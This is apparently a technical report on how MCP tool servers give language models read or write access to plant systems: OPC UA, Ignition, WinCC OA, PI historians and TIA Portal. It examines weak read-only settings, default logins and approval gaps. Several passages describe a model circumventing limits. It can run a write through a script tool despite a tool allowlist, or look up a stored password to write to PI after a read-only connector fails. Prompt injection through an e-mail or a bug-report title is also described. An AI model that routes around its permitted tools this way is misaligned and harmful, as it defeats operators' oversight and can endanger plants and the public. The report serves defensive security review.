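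None of this changes the account the program uses to log in to the OPC UA server. That login is configured separately and can be anonymous (the default), a user name and password, or a certificate. If the program logs in as an operator, its session keeps the operator's write permission even in read-only mode, and only the program's own check prevents a write. Someone who restarts the program with `MCP_READ_ONLY=false` needs no new permission from the server's administrator.

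The changelog lists read-only mode under "Unreleased". A plant running an older build could set the read-only variable and get no protection, quite possibly without a warning. Staff can check by requesting the program's tool list and then calling `opcua_write` by name on a harmless test node.

The quick-start instructions have the user start a test OPC UA server, connect the tool server to it and create a public web address so that the chat application Claude can reach the tools over the internet. The documented settings include no login for the web connection. This is fine with a test server, but someone who repeated the steps with a real plant's address could give anyone who obtained the link access to all 18 tools.

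### A server with no write tool

The read-only server on Glama has three tools. One reads values, and the other two find nodes by name. Because the server has no write tool, users don't have to hide one or remember to turn on a read-only setting. An instruction hidden in an e-mail could make a model read the wrong tank through this server, but not change any values.

The choice of account still matters because the administrator can supply its user name and password in the command that starts the program. If they belong to an operator, anyone who sees the command can use them to write through an ordinary OPC UA client. The program also uses HTTP on port 3000 by default, and its documentation lists no login option for that port, so other people on the network may be able to read the plant's data.

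### Older plants

A plant without OPC UA may still have its predecessor, OPC Classic, which uses COM and DCOM, Microsoft technologies through which Windows programs exchange data, according to the OPC Foundation's *OPC Classic Specification*. NuGet's *Opc.Classic.Mcp 0.1.0-alpha* describes a tool server that offers much the same functions for this equipment. A model can use it to discover and browse servers, read and write values, follow events, manage the settings for data exchange and capture network traffic.

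The underlying library runs on Linux and macOS as well as Windows and doesn't need Microsoft's COM software, according to NuGet's *Opc.Classic 0.4.0-alpha*. The tool server therefore doesn't have to run on an old Windows machine in the control room. The library is an alpha preview, and its developers aren't affiliated with the OPC Foundation. Even so, plant staff can no longer assume that a model can't write to a system just because the system predates OPC UA.

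### Signs of use

Public star and download counts for these servers are small. MCP Market's *Opcua*, which describes kukapay's server when it had two tools, shows zero GitHub stars. Enterprise DNA's *kukapay/opcua-mcp* (2026), a directory entry from 1 June, lists Claude Desktop but no plant equipment under "Tested with". Pkg Stats shows 11 downloads, over an unstated period, for another account's repackaged copy of midhunxavier's server. NuGet's *Opc.Classic.Mcp.linux-arm64 0.4.1-alpha* lists five versions of the OPC Classic tool server's build for Linux on ARM processors, dated from 9 July to 29 August 2026, with between 62 and 129 downloads each.

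These numbers don't show whether any plant uses the programs. A GitHub user can star a project without running it, and a download may come from an automated system or a student with a simulator. Some use may also go uncounted, because users who follow kukapay's instructions copy the code directly from GitHub, which package counters don't record.

### Can rewriting a value undo a write?

PolicyLayer offers a commercial gateway that applies rules to each call between client applications and tool servers. In *write_opcua_node*, PolicyLayer rates kukapay's single-write tool as medium risk. It acknowledges that the tool can change setpoints and equipment state, but classes this as reversible because "nodes can be rewritten", and therefore puts the tool in its "Write" category instead of "Destructive" or "Execute".

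The argument holds for the number in the node. It also holds fairly well for some equipment. If a model sets an office to 23°C instead of 21°C, someone can write 21 again and the room will cool down. But suppose a waterworks sends out 600 cubic metres of water an hour and adds 1 milligram of chlorine per litre. A model changes the setpoint to 10, the dosing pump follows, and an operator restores the 1 after ten minutes. By then, 100 cubic metres have left the plant with 1,000 grams of chlorine instead of 100. Restoring the setpoint doesn't remove that water from the pipes, so someone has to flush it out or warn the people who drink it.

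Restoring the value also requires knowing it, and kukapay's tool doesn't report the old one. Even if the old value was recorded correctly, restoring it would overwrite any change an operator has made since, such as lowering the dose for another reason. Some nodes work as commands, so restoring their value may not undo the effect. For example, if writing 1 starts a batch, writing 0 afterwards won't separate ingredients that have already been mixed.

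PolicyLayer's suggested rule allows `write_opcua_node` up to 30 times a minute and denies every other tool on the server unless the user adds more rules. The limit would stop a model stuck in a loop from making hundreds of changes a minute, but not the chlorine write, which takes one call. As printed, the rule would also let a model change the pump's speed every two seconds while denying it the tool for reading that speed. The gateway can also require approval for the tool, and for a dosing pump that would help much more than a rate limit.

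*Industrial-AIOps*, a tool server on PyPI for 15 industrial protocols, is stricter about writes. In version 0.36.0, from November 2026, its OPC UA tools only read. Ten tools for other protocols can change devices, and the developer rates all ten as high risk. By default they only preview a change, and a real write needs a recorded approver. The program then saves the old value with instructions for restoring it, or records that the change cannot be undone, as when a device has already received a message. The documentation warns that an undo record that overstates what it can reverse is worse than none, because someone will replay it on live equipment. In the waterworks example, an operator could use the saved value to reset the dose to 1, but this would not clean the water already dosed.

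A single risk rating for `write_opcua_node` can't cover every use, because the same tool can change an office thermostat or a chlorine dose. The risk depends on the node and the value, which are the tool's two arguments. PolicyLayer's suggested rule counts calls without checking either argument.

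## SCADA platforms: Ignition and WinCC OA

Tool servers for SCADA platforms can usually reach more of a plant than OPC UA wrappers can. A SCADA platform connects to many PLCs and stores the operators' screens, alarm limits and background scripts. With full write access to the platform at the waterworks, a model could change pump 3's speed and delete the alarm that would alert an operator to the change. Two widely used platforms, Inductive Automation's Ignition and Siemens's WinCC OA, now have MCP servers.

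### Inductive Automation's MCP module

Ignition's central program, the gateway, exchanges data with the PLCs, manages the tags and runs scripts. Engineers build projects for it in an editor called the Designer. On 17 September 2025, Inductive Automation (2025) announced an MCP module for the gateway. The module was then a proof of concept, with release planned for 2026. An early-access version followed on 13 February 2026 and was announced on the company's forum in *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?* (paul-griffith, 2026).

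The full release of Inductive Automation's MCP module will miss its 2026 date. In the forum thread *MCP Module Early Access*, company staff now promise it for February 2027, along with a web page for configuration and some ready-made tools. The early-access version will keep working with Ignition 8.3, but it will get no new features, and the company does not support it.

This early version contains no tools. An engineer creates each tool in the Designer by writing a description for the model and a script that the gateway runs when the model calls the tool. Carl Gould, the company's chief technology officer, told the podcast Manufacturing Hub that the module is intentionally a minimum viable product. The company wants to define guardrails before it ships tools that it will have to support for years.

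Whether a tool can write therefore depends first on its script. An engineer at the waterworks could create `get_pump_status` with `system.tag.readBlocking`, which reads tags. If a colleague later added a `system.tag.writeBlocking` call to reset a fault counter, the tool would write to the plant, but its name and description would stay the same.

A script can also be much narrower than a general write tool. A tool called `set_pump_3_speed` could accept one number, reject anything outside 20 to 45 Hz and write to a single tag. The model couldn't name a different tag, and a second engineer could review the script in a minute.

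The write also depends on the rights the gateway gives the running script. Inductive Automation has not yet published a manual for the module, and the setup instructions cover who may call the tools but not what the scripts may do. Engineers can test this by creating a tool that tries to write to a test tag whose permissions exclude the model's login.

The engineer lists the tools available to a model in a configuration file on the gateway. Inductive Automation's sample uses an asterisk, which exposes every tool in the project. The company warns that this could clutter the model's input and suggests naming individual tools instead. Naming them is also safer, because with the asterisk, anyone who adds a write tool to the project for another purpose also gives it to every model that uses the configuration. A gateway can host several MCP servers at separate addresses, according to Inductive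 Automation's *Ignition MCP Server*, so a plant could set up one with read-only tools for operators and another for engineers.

### API keys and loosened settings

A client application logs in to the module with an API key, a secret string that an administrator creates on the gateway. The administrator assigns security levels to the key, and the MCP server's configuration specifies which level a client needs. The company's sample configuration requires only `Authenticated`, the basic level. When a user could not connect, a staff member recommended creating a separate level for the key, believing that keys with only the basic level "more or less don't work". A separate level also lets an administrator withdraw the model's access without affecting other users.

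Many early users could not connect because the gateway rejected their requests with a 403 "Forbidden" error. While looking for the cause, they removed protections. Several stopped requiring encrypted connections for API keys, and one set the server's permissions to `Public` but still got the error. Another, in a thread hosted by Inductive Automation, had added the key's level to the gateway's write permissions, but that did not work either. One user got the module working with a custom security level and two extra fields in a configuration file, but a later user who had both still got the error.

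Most of these people were working on test systems, where such experiments do little harm. The settings become risky when somebody copies them to a production gateway. Anyone who can record the traffic on an unencrypted connection can read the key, and if the key has write permission on the gateway, they may be able to use it to change the gateway's configuration without using any MCP tool.

### What users ask for

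Inductive Automation surveyed the people who downloaded the module. About 75% were controls or automation engineers, and about 80% wanted agents to help develop projects, for example by writing scripts or building operator screens. Data analysis and live troubleshooting ranked somewhat lower.

Forum users made similar requests. They asked for tools that let the model create and edit screens, and read the gateway's logs to check its own work. One integrator said a customer wanted a text box where employees could ask questions about the plant's database, because many engineers didn't know which screen showed the data they needed. Another user had connected Claude but couldn't use it because of data security rules, and a forum member suggested running an open model on a local server.

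Editing a project is also a form of write access, even if no pump changes speed at the time. Suppose a model builds a new screen and links the stop button for pump 3 to pump 4. The mistake has no effect until an operator presses the button, perhaps weeks later. Pressing it makes no tool call, so no approval prompt appears. A person has to catch the error by reviewing the screen when the model saves it, or by testing the button before operators use it.

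Inductive Automation's staff said in the thread that they had no plans for ready-made tools that create project resources such as screens, but independent developers already offer such tools.

### Three community servers for Ignition

Three community servers give a model more or less complete access to Ignition. Two are called `ignition-mcp`, so this comparison identifies the servers by developer.

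| | jsgorana | Nodeblue | WhiskeyHouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 43 | 17 | 37 |
| What enables tag writes | `IGNITION_ALLOW_WRITES=true` | `--enable-writes` | The address of the gateway's tag script, which reading also needs |
| Who can change that | Anyone who can edit the client application's configuration | Anyone who can edit the start command | Anyone who can edit the tool server's settings |
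| A tool for running any script? | No | Yes, with the same option | Yes, with a separate setting |
| Login to the gateway | API key and a shared secret | User name and password, `admin` in the example | API key, or a user name and password |

Ignition's built-in web interface covers configuration but not live tag values, so all three servers need extra scripts on the gateway to read pump 3's speed. The gateway's administrator publishes these scripts at web addresses with WebDev, an Ignition add-on, and so has some control that the settings on an engineer's laptop cannot override.

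The **jsgorana** server is read-only until someone sets `IGNITION_ALLOW_WRITES` to true, according to the *ignition-mcp* entry in the package directory of Socket, a security company. Each write also needs the argument `confirm=true`, which the model is supposed to set after the user approves, but the server has no way to verify that the user did. To delete a project, the model has to repeat the project's exact name, which would prevent an accidental deletion but not a deliberate one that was a mistake.

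Users who only want to read data are likely to enable writes too. Reading live values, alarms and history requires a helper project on the gateway, which the developer calls the bridge. In the quickstart, users enable writes so that the assistant can install the bridge, and no later step disables them. An engineer who followed the quickstart to ask about pump 3's speed would therefore give the model the ability to change it. The developer also documents how to install the bridge manually, which should avoid the need to enable writes.

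An administrator can limit tag writes to certain paths with `IGNITION_TAG_WRITE_ALLOWLIST`, but the list is empty by default, and an empty list restricts nothing. The list also covers only direct tag writes. With writes enabled, the model could use `project_import` to load a project containing a script that writes to a tag outside the list.

The instructions tell the administrator to give the API key both read and write access to the gateway before anyone has decided to allow writes. Only the tool server's own check then prevents unwanted writes, as with the read-only mode in mwieczorkiewicz's OPC UA wrapper. Changes made with the API key appear in Ignition's audit log under the key's name, but tag writes go through the bridge, which has a separate log. Someone investigating why a pump sped up would have to check both logs.

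**Nodeblue**, which sells an industrial AI platform called Nexus, offers this smaller server, *ignition-mcp-server*, for free. Most of its 17 tools read project files and need no connection to a gateway. Two more read live values and history. The server disables the remaining live tools, `write_tag` and `execute_script`, by default, and the start-up option `--enable-writes` enables both together. Letting the model set a pump's speed therefore also means letting it run scripts.

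In Nodeblue's example, the server logs in to the gateway as `admin`. If this is a real administrator account, the gateway's permissions will probably block very little. Nodeblue describes live writes in the free server as unaudited and reserves audited, human-approved writes for Nexus. Its roadmap lists live writes under version 0.3 and the write option under version 0.5, so writes may be enabled in older copies.

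The gateway's administrator can enforce read-only access more reliably than the start-up option does. Nodeblue's live tools use four scripts on the gateway, with separate addresses for reading tags, writing tags, running scripts and querying history. If the administrator installs only the scripts for reading tags and querying history, the model has no address to send a write to, even if someone starts the tool server with `--enable-writes`.

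An earlier version of the WhiskeyHouse server generated more than 45 tools from Ignition's OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of the gateway's web interface, according to MCP Market. The current version has 37 hand-written tools, according to Glama's *ignition-mcp*. They include `write_tag`, which has no setting to disable it, and `run_gateway_script`, which is disabled unless `IGNITION_MCP_ENABLE_SCRIPT_EXECUTION` is set to true.

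`read_tags` and `write_tag` both need the address of the gateway's tag script, so entering it to enable reading also enables writing. The script, printed in Glama's *WebDev Endpoint Setup Guide*, reads tags if a request contains a list of them and writes a value if the request contains one tag and a value. An administrator who wants only reading can delete the few lines that write, and the gateway will then return an error for every write request. As printed, the script returns "ok" without checking the result of the write.

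Several other tools can change the gateway without requiring either setting. If the login has sufficient privileges, the model can delete a project or a tag provider, which is the source of a whole group of tags. The tool server's default username is `admin` and its default password is `password`. The setup guide and the main instructions use different names for the login settings, so an administrator who follows the guide could leave the default login in place without noticing.

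### Why a script tool defeats a list of permitted tools

Suppose an administrator permits `read_tag` and `execute_script` on Nodeblue's server but blocks `write_tag`. The model can still pass this line to `execute_script`:

`system.tag.writeBlocking(['[default]Pump3/Speed'], [40])`

If the gateway lets the script write, the pump speeds up just as it would after a call to `write_tag`. Other short scripts could acknowledge alarms or delete tags. A list of permitted tags inside the tool server doesn't prevent this, because the script never passes through the code that checks the list. A model with access to the script tool can do whatever a script on that gateway can do, even if the server offers no individual write tools.

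A tool server that searches each script for forbidden words such as `writeBlocking` can still miss writes, because Python can assemble a function's name from pieces while the script runs. A script could also call a function in the plant's own script library that performs a write. Even without malicious intent, a model may find such a route when it tries another way to complete the task after an error.

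An approval prompt also helps less with a script than with a simple write. An engineer can judge "write 40 to pump 3" at a glance, but judging forty lines of code takes time and some knowledge of Ignition. After approving several scripts like Nodeblue's own example, which only reads a conveyor's speed, an engineer may not read the next one closely.

WhiskeyHouse's script for running other scripts has safeguards, but some do less than an administrator might expect. It accepts a time limit of up to 60 seconds, which a comment in the code describes as enforced, but the code only measures how long the script took. A script stuck in a loop would keep running. The code also logs each attempt with the first 12 characters of a hash of the script's text. After an incident, an investigator could check whether a suspected script matches those characters but could not recover the script from them.

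The setup guide recommends further restrictions, including a check that the caller has the administrator role. This would keep ordinary users out, but the tool server would then need an administrator's login, which it would also use for its other tools, including the one that deletes projects. A plant that doesn't need the script tool can avoid this problem by not installing the tool's script on the gateway.

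In Inductive Automation's own module, an engineer writes the script in advance and the model supplies only the arguments. A list of permitted tools therefore limits what the model can do, unless an engineer creates a tool whose argument is itself a script to run.

### The MCP server for WinCC OA

ETM professional control, the Siemens subsidiary that develops WinCC OA, publishes the *WinCC OA MCP Server*. WinCC OA's GitHub page lists the server among the team's examples, which Siemens provides "as-is" and without warranty. Siemens also promotes the server as the link between plants and cloud-based models such as Claude and Gemini, so a customer who reads only the promotion might expect a product with the usual support.

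Siemens' *SIMATIC WinCC V8.2* lists an MCP server among the June 2026 new features of WinCC, which is a separate platform from WinCC OA. Settings and warnings for the WinCC OA server don't necessarily apply to the WinCC server.

The WinCC OA server runs as a process inside the SCADA project. It has tools to read, write and create data points, WinCC OA's equivalent of tags. One of ETM's example requests is "Set the setpoint for pump P-101 to 50%". Client applications log in with a token, a secret string that the administrator puts in the server's configuration file and in each client's settings. Any string will work, though ETM recommends generating a random one.

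The sample configuration has one token and no user names, so an operator and an engineer with different rights in WinCC OA would have the same rights through the model. For connections from another computer, the instructions add an option that allows unencrypted HTTP. The token then travels in plain text unless the plant encrypts the connection another way.

### Which tools load

The administrator chooses the tools in a line of the configuration file that begins with `TOOLS=`. Leaving `datapoints/dp_set` out of this line removes the tool for writing values. The documented sample has changed between versions:

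| Version | Sample `TOOLS` setting | Can the model write values? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.0 | Reading, writing and data point types | Yes |
| 1.3.1 | Reading, writing, OPC UA connections, dashboards and a list of processes | Yes |
| Newer instructions on GitHub | One line with writing, followed by a read-only line labeled "Default" | Depends on which line takes effect |

In version 1.3.1, ETM professional control included a read-only line but left it inactive. The newer WinCC OA instructions call that line a "safe starting point", but both it and the line that permits writing are active. Programs that read configuration files often keep the last value, in which case the read-only line, which comes second, would take effect. Since this isn't guaranteed, an administrator should delete the line that permits writing, then check the tool list a client receives.

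Another example of a read-only configuration in the same instructions mistakenly includes `opcua/opcua_connection`, which the instructions elsewhere tell administrators to leave out to prevent writes. Someone who copied this example could let the model change how the SCADA system connects to equipment, even though the model had no tool for setting a pump's speed.

The list of tools to exclude has also grown, from two in version 1.2.0 to about twenty. Besides writing values, a model may now be able to delete alarm settings, change which measurements the system archives and stop its processes. Some tools are riskier in combination than separately. `pv_range_set`, for example, changes the permitted minimum and maximum of a data point. If WinCC OA limits pump 3 to 50 Hz, a model with both this tool and `dp_set` could raise the limit to 500 and then write 400, and the range check would accept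 the wrong value even though it was working correctly. A plant that allows a model to write values should therefore not give it the tools that change ranges and alarms.

Richard Janisch, an independent developer, offers a VS Code extension that installs the WinCC OA server with a setup wizard. According to Glama's *WinCC OA MCP Server*, the server's default tools include writing and creating data points. By default, the server also accepts connections on all of the computer's network interfaces, so other machines may be able to reach it if the firewall permits, though they would still need the token. Glama lists searching data points and checking the status of processes among the extension's main uses. Neither requires write access, but the default settings provide it.

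### Limits that only the model reads

The WinCC OA server also comes with written guidance for particular industries, which the administrator selects with the `WINCCOA_FIELD` setting. ETM professional control's *Oil & Gas Industry Instructions* sets a maximum pressure of 100 bar and a flow range of 0 to 1,000 cubic metres an hour. It tells the model not to modify safety-critical data points without explicit authorization and to treat emergency shutdown systems as read-only.

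These instructions probably prevent some mistakes. A model that has read them is more likely to question a request for 120 bar, and an administrator can add rules for a particular plant without writing code. But the instructions are only text in the model's input, so the model may overlook them in a long conversation. It also has to recognise which data points are safety-critical, which may be hard if their names are old abbreviations.

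If the model does send 120 bar, a range on the data point or a limit in the PLC program has to reject the value. For the emergency shutdown system, the plant can go further and deny the tool server's process all write access.

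## Historians: when access to records includes the power to change them

A plant that wants advice from a language model has good reason to connect its historian first. The historian stores readings from the whole plant in one place, so the model can help an engineer investigate why pump 3 stopped on Tuesday without connecting to the PLCs. Reading past data can't open a valve, but historians such as AVEVA's PI System and GE's Historian also accept changes to their records, and PI can send values back to the control system.

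AVEVA, an industrial software company, sells both PI, which it acquired with the developer OSIsoft, and a separate product called AVEVA Historian. *AI Powered OT DevOps* (Hawkes, 2026), a presentation by an AVEVA product manager, lists plain-language analysis of past and live data among the uses of a connected model. It also lists updating SCADA screens and configuring points (PI's word for tags), both of which need write access.

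Hawkes warned that a model could also overwhelm a production historian just by reading from it. In Hawkes's example, a user asks about one boiler's performance over the last month. The model finds 200 boilers, requests a month of data for all of them, and requests them one by one when that times out. The default limits on PI's web interface are high. They allow each client 1,000 requests a second and 150,000 items per request, or 150 million items a second in principle.

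A developer can avoid such detours by fixing the queries in advance instead of letting the model choose them. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant from energy company GE Vernova that answers questions about control logic. In an earlier design, a model planned how to use eight predefined operations. The researchers replaced it with fixed plans and tested both designs on 40 questions. The fixed plans used a twentieth of the tokens (the units of text a model processes), took a third of the time and retrieved the same items on every run. The model now mostly explains the results, and the assistant's connection to the plant is read-only.

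### What the programming interfaces allow

PI stores measurements in its Data Archive. A second component, the Asset Framework (AF), describes the equipment: it records that pump 3 has a speed and a bearing temperature, and which tag holds each. Programs can reach both through PI Web API. With enough rights, a program can make four kinds of change:

| Change | Example at the waterworks | Result |
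|---|---|---|
| Insert a value | Add a reading for 03:00, when the sensor was offline | The gap disappears, whether or not the reading is true |
| Replace a value | Change a bearing temperature from 90°C to 60°C | Later queries return 60 |
| Delete a value | Remove the 90°C reading | The overheating leaves no trace in the trend |
| Edit the asset model | Link pump 3's bearing temperature to pump 4's tag | Questions about pump 3 return pump 4's readings, although every stored value is correct |

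Replacing a stored value takes very little code. In an example from MathWorks, the maker of the engineering software MATLAB, one line overwrites two stored temperatures with chosen timestamps. OPC UA's HistoryUpdate service offers similar operations on historians that support it.

PI Web API accepts writes unless an administrator turns them off or the account lacks the rights. According to AVEVA's *Read-only mode*, the setting `DisableWrites` blocks all changes to the PI System and is false by default. In AVEVA's *Configuration properties*, the description of the setting covers only writes to the Asset Framework (AF). An administrator who relies on it should therefore test it by trying both to change a stored value and to edit the asset model.

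Some plants run several copies of the Data Archive, but connecting the model to a secondary copy does not guarantee read-only access. AVEVA has a setting that makes secondary copies read-only for programs that use its software library, but a program that connects directly to one copy can still write to it.

GE's Historian User API can read and write measurements but can only read tags, and it has no access to alarms or events. A tool server built on this interface could falsify pump 3's temperature but couldn't redefine its tag. Each program has only the access that the historian's administrator has granted, so a read-only account would also block the false temperature. But GE's *Historian REST APIs*, the manual for a separate web interface, shows a login request from a client whose name ends in `admin`. A developer who copies this sample may get far more access than an advisory tool needs.

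### How a changed record leads to bad advice

Some changes to historian records are legitimate. MathWorks' *Update Invalid Data of Tag in AVEVA PI Data Archive* shows how an engineer can find invalid values in the archive and replace them with correct ones from a backup. A model with the same access could do this tedious work, but it might also fill in values that no sensor measured.

Suppose pump 3's bearing reads 60°C for 20 hours of a day and 90°C for the other four. The average is 65°C and the maximum is 90°C. Someone asks a model to clean up sensor errors, and it mistakes the four hours of high readings for errors and replaces them with 60°C. The average and maximum are now both 60°C. A month later the bearing fails, and an engineer asks whether it had ever run hot. The model searches the record correctly and answers no. Fu and Gabriel warn that naming the wrong cause can mislead the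 response to an incident. Here, even a model that reasoned perfectly would name the wrong cause, as would a person, because both would be relying on the altered record.

An approval prompt on the second request wouldn't help, because that request only reads. The damage also spreads to programs that never had write access. Hawkes described an attack on a software project in which someone hid instructions in the title of a bug report. The AI agent that sorted the reports couldn't publish software, but the attack spread through a cache the agent shared with the process that built the nightly release. In the same way, a model with write access can put an error into a historian, where a maintenance program reads it and trusts it.

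Keeping a model's contributions separate from the measurements limits this damage. *Plant Memory* (2026) presents a tool server for maintenance records with 13 tools, only one of which writes. That tool stores a technician's answer as a proposed fact and cannot change verified knowledge. The server also instructs the client application to describe proposed facts as unverified. A plant could similarly write corrections in its historian to a second tag, such as `P3_BearingTemp_Corrected`, and leave the sensor's own tag unchanged. The engineer investigating the failed bearing could then compare the two.

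An audit trail helps after a record has been changed. On 20 May, AVEVA (2026) announced PI Audit Reporter, a product for reviewing PI's audit trails. But someone has to suspect the record before checking its audit trail, and four readings of 60°C don't look suspicious.

### Output points: when the historian writes to a controller

PI collects data through programs called interfaces, which usually carry values from the equipment to the archive. An output point reverses the direction. According to AVEVA's *Output points*, in the manual for its Modbus interface, an engineer can use one to write a value to a register in a PLC. For pump 3, this could work as follows:

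1. An engineer creates the output point `P3_SpeedOut` and assigns it to the PLC register that holds the speed setpoint.
2. The engineer enters another tag, `P3_SpeedAdvice`, as the output point's source.
3. A program writes 40 to `P3_SpeedAdvice` with the current time.
4. The interface picks up the new value and writes 40 to the PLC, and the pump changes speed.

The source tag can belong to any data source, so its name and origin need not suggest a connection to a PLC. An engineer can also leave out the source tag, and then writing to the output point itself sends the value. OSIsoft's *Learn about output point configurations* specifies that, for the interface to OPC Classic servers, the point can be updated by any means, so a model's tool call works as well as an operator's entry.

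A new value triggers an output only if its timestamp is more recent than the previous value's. Replacing last Tuesday's reading therefore changes the record but doesn't affect the pump, while writing a value with the current time can affect both. The new value doesn't have to differ from the last one, so writing 40 twice sends 40 twice.

Engineers can add conditions to the trigger. AVEVA's *Output points* for DNP3, a protocol common at electricity and water utilities, lists options such as sending a value only when it has changed, risen or fallen. These conditions reduce unnecessary writes but don't check whether a value is sensible, so a jump from 40 to 400 Hz counts as a rise.

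As with some OPC UA writes, a success status doesn't guarantee that the equipment received the value. OSIsoft's *Output points* recommends reading the value back through a separate input point.

An output point can turn a language model's advice into control of equipment. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) describes a system in which a language model builds a digital model of a production process and links it to live data, and one of the system's tools writes to the historian. Suppose the waterworks has a similar tool, and its model writes a recommended pump speed to `P3_SpeedAdvice` for operators to see on a screen. After a year, a controls engineer who is tired of copying the number by hand makes `P3_SpeedAdvice` the source of an output point. The model now sets the pump's speed, even though the model, its tools, its account and its approval settings have not changed.

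AVEVA's *Overview of Read-Only and Read-Write interfaces* strongly recommends the read-only version of an interface, which lacks the functions for writing to equipment, and describes it as sufficient in most cases. For interfaces without such a version, AVEVA's *Disable read-write interface updates to the data source* describes an option labeled "Disable all outputs from PI". A plant that needs outputs can list the permitted output points, or have the control system fetch and validate the value itself. Staff who don't know whether their plant uses output points can check the interface's log, which records the number of input and output points each time the interface starts. Rockwell Automation also documents output tags that another tag can trigger, so PI isn't the only historian to check.

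### Four connectors and what makes them read-only

In May 2026, Hawkes presented an MCP server for AVEVA Historian as an idea for the future, with `search_tags` and `get_assets` as example tools. By September, AVEVA had a conference session on the subject, which AVEVA (2026) described as feeding time-series data into AI models for queries and "automated decision support". Both example tools read data, but the description doesn't cover which account the server would use or whether the underlying programming interface would reject writes.

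AVEVA also plans a separate MCP server for PI. Afshari (2026), in *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure*, promised access to all of PI's data, context and events, and listed "system configuration" among the tasks AI could help staff with. If that help includes changing the configuration as well as explaining it, the server will need write access.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries monitors gas turbines around the world and built its own MCP server for PI. AVEVA's *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries* explains that models can use the server to access AF tags, time-series data and event frames (PI's records of events with a start and an end). These uses all involve reading. The description doesn't cover the server's code or the account it uses, which determine whether it could also write.

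**An independent connector for PI.** Pkg Stats' *indyiq-pi-mcp* reproduces the README of a tool server with eight tools, all described as read-only. The tools themselves impose this limit. The user can supply the name and password of any PI account, and PI Web API accepts writes by default. The README's sample configuration for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also approves all eight tools in advance, so the model "never pauses to ask permission". This is reasonable for read-only tools, but the approval would also cover any write action that an update added to the `pi_point` tool.

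The tool `pi_system` offers `batch`, and PI Web API's batch function can bundle many requests, including writes. Before a plant relies on the label, a reviewer should check in the code that the connector passes on only read requests.

Flow Software has built an MCP server into Timebase Historian, so a plant doesn't need to install a separate program. The company's *Historian MCP Server* describes tools to "access and analyze" data. The server is still in beta. Its sample configuration uses unencrypted HTTP and contains no login, although the historian also has a port for encrypted connections. An administrator can connect with Postman, a program for testing web interfaces, and see every tool the server offers.

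| Connector | Do the tools only read? | Does the account prevent writes? | Does the interface underneath prevent writes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVEVA Historian | The two example tools do | Not specified | Not specified |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | The described uses do | Not specified | Not specified |
| indyiq-pi-mcp | Yes, according to its README | Only if the user chooses a read-only account | Not by default |
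| Timebase Historian | The description suggests so | No login in the sample | Not specified |

### One account, two tools

Suppose the waterworks installs `indyiq-pi-mcp` with `DisableWrites` still set to false and an account called `pi-reports`. Despite its name, the account has write access, which somebody needed years ago for a script that enters laboratory results.

An engineer asks the model to change pump 3's recorded bearing temperature from 90°C to 60°C. The model can't, because it has no tool for this. A colleague later installs a second tool server for cleaning up data, with a tool called `replace_value`, and copies the user name and password from the first server's configuration. When the engineer repeats the request, the model calls the new tool and PI accepts the change.

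Nothing changed in PI between Monday and Friday, including the account's rights, and PI's administrator received no request to approve. The first connector's README is still accurate, and anyone who reviews only that connector will conclude that the model can't write to PI. The only new obstacle is the approval prompt, because the advance approval names only the first connector's eight tools.

The second tool's capabilities depend on protections outside both tool servers. The table is based on the assumptions that `replace_value` also accepts the current time and that pump 3 has an output point.

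| Protection in place | Can the model falsify an old reading? | Can it change pump 3's speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first connector's read-only tools | Yes | Yes |
| PI Web API blocks all writes | Not through PI Web API | Not through PI Web API |
| The interface has its outputs disabled | Yes | Not through PI |
| `pi-reports` has only read rights | No | Not through PI |

Blocking writes in PI Web API is not enough, because a tool server can also write to PI through AVEVA's software library. Making the `pi-reports` account read-only blocks writes by both routes, but it would also stop the laboratory script from writing, so the script needs its own account. If the plant wants the data-cleaning tool, the tool needs a third account, with write access only to tags that no output point uses.

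Claude Code may already have the second tool. It can read files and run commands on the engineer's computer, normally after asking permission, and the sample configuration stores the PI password in one of Claude Code's settings files. If the read-only connector returned an error, the model could look up the password and send a write to PI Web API with a single command.

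## Engineering tools: models that edit and load controller programs

A change to a controller's program can remove the limits that protect the equipment from a bad setpoint. Suppose pump 3's PLC contains this line, which limits the speed to 35 Hz whatever setpoint arrives:

`#SpeedOut := MIN(IN1 := #SpeedSetpoint, IN2 := 35.0);`

While tidying up the program, a model could mistype the PLC's output limit as 350.0 Hz instead of 35.0 Hz. Once the new version is loaded, a mistaken setpoint of 400 Hz would produce an output of 350 Hz. The limit was the last layer that could have stopped the mistaken setpoint, and the model effectively removed it without writing a setpoint itself.

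Several tool servers now let a model edit controller programs through Siemens's TIA Portal. They differ mainly in how much they support of the process from editing code to loading it onto a controller.

### From an exported file to a running controller

| Stage | What happens | Does the running plant change? |
|---|---|---|
| Export | TIA Portal copies program code into files | No |
| Edit or import | The project on the engineer's computer changes | Not yet |
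| Compile | TIA Portal checks the code and translates it for the PLC | No |
| Download | The new program goes into the PLC | Yes |
| Online changes | Someone changes live values or stops the PLC | Yes |

Packt's *Downloading to the PLC* describes the download as the point at which an offline change goes to the controller. A model without a download tool can still affect the pump, because its edits stay in the project. If a colleague corrects an alarm text the next week and downloads the program, the model's 350 goes into the PLC along with the correction. The colleague approves the download without having seen the model's edit, so somebody should compare the project with the program in the PLC before the download.

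A download can also change setpoints indirectly. PLC programs keep many values in data blocks, and the project stores a start value for each. If a model adds a variable to a block of code, the next download may reset the related data blocks to their start values. If an operator had set pump 3 to 32 Hz, its setpoint could then revert to a speed an engineer entered years ago.

### One Windows group for every stage

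The wrappers all depend on TIA Portal Openness, a programming interface that lets other software operate TIA Portal. Siemens' *TIA Portal Openness* (2019), the manual for version 16, covers every stage in the table. A program can export, import and delete blocks, as well as compile, download and go online. The current manual, Siemens' *TIA Portal Openness* (2026), is for version 21, so plant engineers should check the details below against the version they use.

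Installing Openness creates a Windows user group called "Siemens TIA Openness". Whenever a program connects through Openness, TIA Portal checks that the Windows user running it belongs to this group, either directly or through another group. An administrator who adds an "Engineers" group therefore lets all its members connect programs this way. The group has no separate memberships for exporting, importing and downloading.

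A second check applies to the program itself. When a program tries to connect to a running TIA Portal, the user gets a prompt to allow the connection once, always allow it, or refuse it. Choosing "always allow" adds the program to a whitelist in the Windows registry. The entry contains the program's path, its modification date and a hash, a code calculated from the file's contents that would change if the program were modified. An administrator can also create the entry directly, so the user never gets the prompt.

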